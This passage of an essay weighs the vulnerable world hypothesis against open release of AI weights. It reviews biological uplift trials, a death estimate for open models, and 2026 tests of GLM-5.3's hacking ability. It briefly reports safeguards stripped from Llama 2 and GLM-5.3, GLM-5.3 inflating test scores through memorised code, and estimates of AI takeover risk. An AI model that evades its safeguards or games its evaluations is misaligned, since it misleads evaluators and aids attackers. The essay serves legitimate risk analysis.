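That leaves policing and global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Global governance would then be necessary to deal with any country that refused to watch its citizens closely enough, since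 for some technologies one such country would be enough to cause disaster.

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people timid and conventional. A world government could adopt a harmful ideology, with no rival states left to show a better way. Even a system built in advance and kept switched off would be a step towards what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But he doubts that people could safely wait for a clear threat before building it, because the work would take years and there might be only days or hours of warning.

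He does not say whether these powers would be worth having overall. He claims that the possibility of a black ball is a reason in their favour, and that this reason is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He also lists much milder measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service so that people do not buy their own machines. This does not require anyone to wear a camera, and it is very similar to offering a hosted model instead of downloadable weights.

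### Are small groups becoming deadlier?

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, soon after Bostrom first circulated the paper in 2018. Hanson was sceptical of the claim, then common in the technology world, that guns, germs, hacking and other tools were letting small groups do more and more damage, because nobody had yet shown him "a data series displaying such a trend".

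Hanson also cited Kevin Kelly and Anders Sandberg. Kelly wrote in 2012 that a lone person could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Sandberg plotted an index of weapon lethality, which rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But the Kalashnikov and nuclear weapons came out about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

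Kelly's claim is hard to test, but it isn't absurd. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing the 149 other people on board. There were no airliners 200 years ago, but an arsonist in a crowded wooden theatre might have killed as many people.

The lack of a trend is good evidence against the claim that individuals have steadily become more dangerous, but much weaker evidence against the vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns a level of technology that people might not have reached yet. A graph of deaths per bomb that stopped in July 1945 would not have predicted Hiroshima. Expertise did not always help either. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives", predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

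However, if this defence is right that a past without catastrophe is no evidence against a black ball, it is hard to say what would be, short of an end to invention. Someone who wants to restrict a particular technology therefore needs a more specific reason than the mere possibility of disaster.

Hanson's second worry was that, as lawyers say, "bad cases make bad law". Strong governance might itself produce a disaster, so there are unlikely but extreme scenarios on both sides, and it is very hard to weigh one remote catastrophe against another. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the dangers of the powers he discusses, on the grounds that those dangers are well known. Hanson thought that a long-term analysis should look for new downsides as well as new upsides, and that governments tend to handle extreme scenarios badly.

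The years around 2001 give some support to Hanson's view of governments, but they don't suggest that officials always exaggerate threats from small groups. According to an article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, senior officials under President George W. Bush were so preoccupied with hostile states that they discounted al-Qaeda. Then came the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, which greatly influenced how Bush and his war cabinet thought. Although there were only a handful of letters, they helped to shape national policy.

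### Friendly worlds and open societies

Nielsen proposes an alternative, the *friendly world hypothesis*, that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. This is not the exact opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, because Bostrom's threshold is much lower than the end of civilization. The world might be safe from extinction and still be open to attacks that kill a billion people. Nielsen accepts that there are many positions in between.

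The disagreement depends on whether there are *recipes for ruin*, Nielsen's term for simple, immensely destructive recipes that almost nobody could control. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea of a planet-wide blaze ridiculous. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once they had learned enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that consumed everything.

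This shows that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, but not how likely that is on Earth. Nielsen argues that a simple recipe for ruin could exist even if it has never happened by chance, because chance explores very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while an attacker who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones.

He also observes that a recipe's danger depends on its surroundings. For instance, whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. This gives some support to Brown and Duguid, who thought society could defend itself by changing those surroundings. A vaccine can make a deadly recipe harmless if someone develops it in time.

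Nielsen believed for most of his life that people should pursue science openly and aggressively. The vulnerable world hypothesis has led him to doubt that this principle should hold forever, but he wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society. He suggests, among other things, taxing the harms that AI causes, including those from openly released models. He grants that open models may also bring large benefits to people who never paid for them, which would make a fair tax hard to set.

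The writer Maxwell Tabarrok defends open societies more firmly, arguing that they offer better protection than Bostrom's surveillance and global government would, even if the world is vulnerable. There are good reasons to agree. Free inquiry and economic growth produce vaccines, better software and the wealth to pay for both, and people who can criticise their government can correct its mistakes. A surveillance state could also cause mass death itself, a danger that is part of the wider problem of concentrated power.

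But the defence works only if protective inventions arrive in time. An open society would have no special advantage against easy nukes, because nothing comparable to a vaccine protects people from a nuclear explosion. An objection to watching everyone on Earth also does not automatically apply to smaller restrictions. Many open societies license explosives, and few people think this has made them closed.

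In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes two ways to reduce the risk without relying on universal surveillance or blind hope. He argues that researchers should map the technologies that might exist, so that they can identify "black balls", the ones that would by default destroy civilization, before anyone invents them. He also argues that governments should oppose totalitarianism to try to shrink the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass death even at great cost to themselves.

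Ćirković overstates his complaint that Bostrom treats invention as random and neglects technology policy. Bostrom favours slowing the riskier fields, and he adapts the urn so that a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour. A map of dangerous technologies would help, but one detailed enough to warn researchers away from a simple weapon might also lead an attacker to it, which was Szilard's dilemma.

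The second proposal assumes that membership of the residual can change. Ćirković argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of it. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but if Ćirković is right, a surveillance state built to catch attackers might also create some of them.

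The invented calculation shows that efforts to prevent radicalisation are far more valuable while destructive ability is still rare. If 1 in 10,000 people is able to carry out an attack, the yearly risk is proportional to the number of willing people, so halving that number halves the risk. If everyone is able, halving the number of willing people from 800 to 400 only lowers the yearly risk from over 99.9% to about 98%.

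### From the hypothesis to actual AI models

The vulnerable world hypothesis does not show whether GLM-5.3 or any other current AI model is a black ball, or even that a black ball exists. Bostrom regards its existence as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. If a black ball does exist, it could come from a field in which AI plays little part. Anyone who claims that a particular model creates a type-1 vulnerability has to show that it would make enough willing people able to attack, despite their other limitations, and that the attacks would be devastating.

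The case for withholding a model doesn't depend on the hypothesis either. Suppose a release added one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people. That would be a serious marginal risk, averaging 10,000 extra deaths a year, even though each attack would fall far below Bostrom's threshold.

Real risk estimates need evidence instead of the invented numbers. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a method for estimating risk from a model's test results, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. The paper considers what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helped them plan an attack. The method relies on the tests to establish whether any model actually does this.

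Some researchers on terrorism expect less dramatic changes. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) argues that many of the expected threats are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technologies, much as Cronin found. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important. Neither forecast rules out a rare, completely different kind of attack, but both suggest that such an attack would be a poor guide to how most terrorists will use AI.

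Terrorists already use AI. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on Antonia Juelich's interviews in 2025 and 2026 with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, who said that the group had begun using AI years earlier. Boko Haram wants to rule territory, so most of its members probably don't belong to the apocalyptic residual. An established group like this has money, organisation and time, which a lone member of the residual often lacks, but its aims give it reasons to avoid destroying everything. The most worrying attackers would have such a group's resources and, like the residual, no such reasons for restraint. Aum Shinrikyo had both characteristics. This wealthy Japanese sect released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and had also sought biological and nuclear weapons.

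Keeping a model hosted does not by itself prevent this kind of misuse. Juelich also describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office. The office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. People normally use all four through their developers' services. A plan is far from an attack, but the result weakens any comparison that treats hosted models as safe.

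Juelich also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. This one covers a major cyber, biological or chemical attack and focuses on mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that might contribute to it. On this approach, an attacker needs other people's errors as well as a capable model. Pazzanese (2026) reports the pre-mortem's warning that companies must act now in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*.

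The pre-mortem sets out two scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. The predictions make it easier to test than Bostrom's hypothesis, which specifies no date or technology. But they describe the attack and not its probability, so they can't be checked properly until such an attack takes place.

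## Does AI bring biological weapons within more people's reach?

### Skill, materials and organisation

Besides the knowledge that worried Joy, Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, its own laboratories and a biological programme led by a former graduate student in biology. From 1990 the sect tried several times to make biological weapons and spray them in and around Tokyo, but these attempts are not known to have killed anyone. Its chemical weapons were deadlier. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, though even that fell far short of what its leaders wanted.

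The biological attacks seem to have failed for several reasons. One of the germs was apparently a harmless strain of the kind used in vaccines, and the sect also had trouble growing and spraying its germs. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and several colleagues later interviewed imprisoned members and put some of the blame on the organisation, whose leaders were impulsive and kept the work within a small trusted circle.

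Among other things, the sect lacked *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. An experienced biologist can see that a dish of cells looks unhealthy, or notice that a step has gone wrong before it ruins the next one. How much the need for this skill protects the public is disputed. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, which studies biological risks from AI, argue that the barrier is weak because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

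An AI model can explain a procedure and suggest why an experiment failed, which replaces some of the help a beginner would get from a teacher. It might also make secrecy easier, because a small group that would not risk consulting an outside expert can ask a downloaded model instead.

### The first tests of chatbots

In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots. Within an hour the chatbots had named possible pandemic germs and suggested ways to get them, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exercise had no comparison group. The students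 might have found the same information with a search engine.

Later that year, Anjali Gopal and colleagues held a hackathon with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Participants asked for help obtaining a dangerous virus and made their bad intentions clear. The published version usually refused, but a version the researchers had altered to prevent refusals gave some participants nearly all the key information. The hackathon showed that a downloaded model's safeguards could be removed, but again there was no comparison group using only a search engine.

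The next two studies included that comparison, and neither found a clear effect. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet only and some with a language model as well. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in the plans' viability at least as large as the one RAND found about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants with access to the model gave more accurate answers, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

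The models may have been useful despite these results. Small studies often miss moderate effects, and some of RAND's teams struggled with refusals, which an attacker with an altered open-weight model would not face. The models RAND tested dated from the summer of 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

The early studies measured what people could find out or write down. In 2025 researchers began to test what beginners could do in a laboratory.

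For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave them a harmless but fairly complex three-day task. Three of the five people who had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet finished it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. The results after two attempts are less clear, because the paper reports three successes in total for the internet-only group but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The study is too small to be more than a pilot, which is how Romero-Severson and colleagues present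 it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

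The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. The team calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

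Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the group with AI, 69% grew human cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves some caution, but it's probably the best single summary of the evidence. A modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

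The result surprised specialists and skilled forecasters, who had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. According to a post by one of the trial's authors for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to find the materials and make every stage fit together. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and get better at using the models. In the trial, two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

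### Bad advice and newer models

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That fits the theory that beginners mainly lacked tacit knowledge, which is easier to pick up by watching someone than by reading instructions. A later analysis suggests the theory is only part of the explanation.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a task in which people chose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then did the assembly by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so the trouble seemed to lie in the manual work. But many of the 56 had requested several materials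 and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempt, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and the 12 who finished were 41% of that group.

The true success rate for the manual part may be lower than that, since people who chose correctly may have been generally more careful workers. Even so, the models had often given wrong advice on a problem that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers think a new trial could show more uplift.

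The age of the evidence therefore matters. The participants at Los Alamos used a model that OpenAI released in 2024, and those in the larger trial used models available by August 2025. The larger trial ended 16 months ago, so it does not measure what current models can do. Current models would not necessarily raise success rates dramatically, because better advice does not give anyone manual skill, a laboratory or materials. But unless open-weight models trail hosted ones by more than 16 months, anyone can now download a model at least as capable as those used in the trial.

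Trials are slow, which is a particular problem for open release. Four new leading models came out while the 2025 trial was under way. The METR post proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies do before each release. If a trial finds a serious effect, the company can strengthen the model's safeguards. The post acknowledges that this works only when a release is reasonably reversible, which publishing weights is not.

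The risk of an outbreak would not rise in proportion to the success rate in such a trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. One likely reason is that human-caused outbreaks include accidents by trained scientists, who don't need a chatbot to teach them basic skills. Another is that few novices who gain the skills would want to use them for harm.

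### Computer tasks and trained users

AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three of them.

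There are reasons to discount this a little. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and just ten people did all the written and multiple-choice sets, so a few individuals could influence the results a lot. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was low even with AI, about 17% compared with 5% without it. But the interval excludes any small effect, and the models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them, so a beginner who learned when to rely on the models' answers might have done better still. Nearly 90% of participants said the models' safeguards had given them little difficulty, and most of the models they used were hosted.

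Planning an attack requires more than answering biology questions, and the evidence that AI helps with planning is weaker. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked people with a little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without a model Amazon had not yet released. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. They rated some instructions in the AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the team confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

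Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule this out is weaker than finding that the models would help. The companies could also no longer take reassurance from experts outperforming AI on test questions. On one test of practical virology problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas.

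In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues concluded that AI provides uplift, but mainly for digital tasks, and that physical skill is still a substantial barrier. This conclusion fairly summarises the published experiments, but it may be less true of people who already have some training. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with university-level biology could benefit more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Organised groups can combine a model's advice with people and equipment they already have, and someone inside a legitimate laboratory can get past many other controls.

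The little evidence on trained users supports this. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of its hosted models, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, of scientists using Claude for biological research that concerned the company. Anthropic blocked the scientists, which it could not have done if they had been using a downloaded model.

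Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI turns requests in ordinary language into experiments. People built the lab, keep it stocked and had to step in when equipment failed. Its demonstrations involved no work on cells or animals, and they do not show that a novice could do anything dangerous. But as with Cronin's example of the drone, the person who gives the instructions no longer needs all the skill the task requires.

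### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a technically skilled attacker with more than a million dollars to spend on computing, who could modify a finished model but not build a comparable one from scratch. They trained gpt-oss further, first to stop it refusing harmful requests and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

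OpenAI's hosted model o3 scored higher than the altered model on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In outside tests by SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models that anyone could already download. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but often only slightly. On most of the tests, an existing open-weight model did about as well as gpt-oss had done before the extra training. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. This conclusion helped OpenAI decide to release it.

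This was a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests, since an attacker would modify that version. It probably also exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, because the team didn't give the rival models the same additional training. But the conclusion depends on comparisons with existing open-weight models and with o3. The first overlooks how small increases add up from one release to the next. The second is reassuring only if o3 really was below the threshold, which was OpenAI's own judgement. The later laboratory trial, in which participants could use o3, gives that judgement some support. Neither study provides much evidence about the stronger open-weight models released since, whose developers would need to repeat the exercise.

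### Specialised biological tools

Besides chatbots, the relevant AI includes specialised tools that biologists use to predict the shapes of proteins or design new genetic sequences. They often publish these tools in full. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. About 13 of the 57 (23%) had high potential for misuse, and 8 of those (61.5%) were fully open source. A tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how accessible it was, so developers do not seem to have been holding back the riskier ones. A separate survey found that only 3% of 375 biological tools, or about 11, had any safeguards.

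A protein-design tool is of little use to someone who doesn't know which protein to ask for or what to do with the result. General AI models could reduce the expertise required. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can manage the first steps of using such tools.

Withholding a biological AI tool may not stop others from getting it either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio have built a test of whether AI coding agents can re-create such a tool from limited public information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that if they can, this would undermine keeping the original private as a safeguard. General models and specialised tools therefore can't be assessed entirely separately, because a good enough general model might give someone both the expertise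 and the tool they lack.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Uplift experiments do not measure how many people a release would kill. In mid-2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimated the deaths that would result from releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make biological weapons. He thought this would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded hosted models had the same ability.

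In most years there would be no such deaths, and the average comes mostly from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt assumed covid-19 killed about 30 million people, and guessed that open-weight models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some pandemics would have to be much worse than covid.

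The estimate assumes that safeguards on hosted models would prevent most of the harm. That now looks optimistic, given the Government Accountability Office's results with hosted chatbots. It also assumes that defences against pandemics stay weak, which fits the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that biology favours attackers. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders and removing virology from a model's training data would each reduce the toll.

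The number of attackers is the most uncertain part of the estimate. One critic pointed out that terrorists already have ways to kill far more people than they do, but seldom use them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of willing people greatly lowers the risk, but replied that probabilities this low require only an occasional attempt by someone slightly competent. A widely reported first attack might also inspire imitators, as mass shootings have. Another critic thought 0.1 points was too low. Nobody has the data to settle this, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

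It also applies only if a model has reached the required level. At the time, Greenblatt estimated about a 35% chance that o3 had, if a skilled user got the most out of it. The laboratory trial has since given some reason to lower that figure for o3, but not for later models.

Greenblatt predicted 100,000 deaths a year but did not campaign against release, because he was more afraid that AI systems would eventually take control from humanity. He put the chance of this at roughly 30% and thought it could kill most or all people. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies examine and modify capable models, and may make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thought these benefits would probably reduce the risk of a takeover enough to outweigh the deaths.

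Such a small benefit could be enough because, with about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in 80,000 would save 100,000 lives in expectation, offsetting the expected deaths from a year's release. But Greenblatt conceded that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more powerful. If that raised the chance of extinction by one in 80,000, it would double those expected deaths. No one can measure effects that small, so the conclusion rests mostly on a judgement about whether open weights raise or lower the risk of extinction overall.

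Critics particularly doubted the benefit to research. One looked for safety research that used the largest open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found very little, because researchers mostly used much smaller models. If so, a developer could publish its small models and keep the largest ones hosted, and most of the research would continue. Greenblatt thought larger open models would become more useful as the software for studying them improved, but acknowledged this was uncertain. He also said the case for release would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their hosted models.

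Greenblatt did not campaign for release either. He thought a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively and on its own authority, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He also expected open release to start doing more harm than good once models could greatly speed up AI research, survive and spread on their own, or help invent new biological weapons.

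## What happened when strong hacking ability reached open models?

The AI industry came fairly close to testing the case against open release in 2026, when strong hacking ability reached open models. Nobody would run such a test with biological weapons, because it would mean publishing a model that helps people make them and counting the deaths. In April, Anthropic withheld a model from the public because it was so good at attacking software. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that did nearly as well in at least one comparison.

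### The warnings of April

Anthropic announced the withheld model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It could write a sophisticated *exploit* without human help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's makers never intended. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected many other models to gain this ability, which would make serious attacks much easier. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos only to selected defenders of important software, through Project Glasswing. It warned that if the ability spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

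Other people made bolder predictions, some of which Lambert later collected. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thought it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", because attackers would have a supply of unknown flaws in almost all software. On 28 April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) made the more modest forecast that attackers would probably make more use of known but unrepaired flaws over the following months, raising the risk of data breaches and large-scale disruption.

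Some of these forecasts are easier to check than others. Anthropic gave no date and said only that the results could be severe, so hardly any outcome would refute its forecast. Wiblin's forecast is much easier to refute, since criminals might get such a model and cause no disaster. Chmura's forecast of more exploitation can be tested in principle, but attacks were likely to increase somewhat anyway.

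In July, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that people were worrying about the wrong model. Z.AI had released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, and criminals could run it privately to help with many stages of their work. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of a hosted Claude model from February. Attackers therefore already had a fairly capable open-weight model before its stronger successor appeared, which makes it harder to compare conditions before and after the successor's release.

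### Z.AI releases GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled conditions. *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI's description accompanying the weights, lists the model's scores on several tests.

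| Test | Task | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws | 84.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in a browser component | 54.4% | 24.4% | 78.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Build working exploits | 130 of 869 | 39 of 869 | 293 of 869 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best hosted models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Still, it more than doubled its predecessor's scores on both exploitation tests within about two months. The CyberGym results may slightly overstate how well it compares with Fable 5, because Z.AI tested Fable 5 with a fallback that passes some requests to another model.

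Z.AI built both GLM models on the same base and wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during later training. This supports the first premise of the argument, that general ability brings destructive ability with it. But the support is limited because, according to Axios, Z.AI had also trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. These accounts don't show how much of the ability would have appeared without that practice.

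Z.AI presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It reported that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them around 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). SC Media describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, while Axios calls more than 1,000 high or critical, so it is unclear how serious they were. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used the model.

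The two-week delay was a compromise between permanent restriction and immediate release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no date for lifting the requirement. Z.AI published the weights at the end of August under a licence that allows almost any use. The download page has since recorded about 410,000 downloads in one month and lists 37 compressed versions made from the original. The number of users may be lower, because one person can download a model many times, but with so many copies already made, a company could achieve little by withdrawing the weights.

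### Independent tests

On 17 September CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic's analysis followed on 29 September. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues also found that people could easily get around GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with Z.AI's and had withheld Mythos, so it had an interest in finding open release dangerous. But other testers also found that GLM-5.3 had strong hacking abilities, and Fasano and colleagues granted that these abilities could help defenders too.

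Irregular, an AI security company, tested the model on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps across a network. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. The gap looks much wider here than in Anthropic's comparison, partly because GPT-6 Astra is newer than Mythos Preview and partly because a long attack fails if any necessary step fails.

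Irregular also found that memorisation may inflate scores for finding flaws. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, which is easier than finding a flaw that nobody has planted. Hosted models do this too, so the problem affects comparisons between models less than claims about what any of them could do with unfamiliar software.

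When Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, it averaged 8.34 points out of 16, compared with 3.37 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. It reached the highest level of attack on eight of the 41 tasks, and GLM-5.2 on none. In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 had averaged only 0.61, far below GLM-5.2, but staff noticed that it had never submitted anything to the grading tool on 32 tasks and corrected the settings. The whole set cost about $680 to run, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

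Z.AI's own score is equivalent to about 8.7 points on the same scale, so the institute's result broadly confirms it. However, the tasks used already public flaws in one browser component, without the protections that normally surround it. An attacker would also have to get past those protections.

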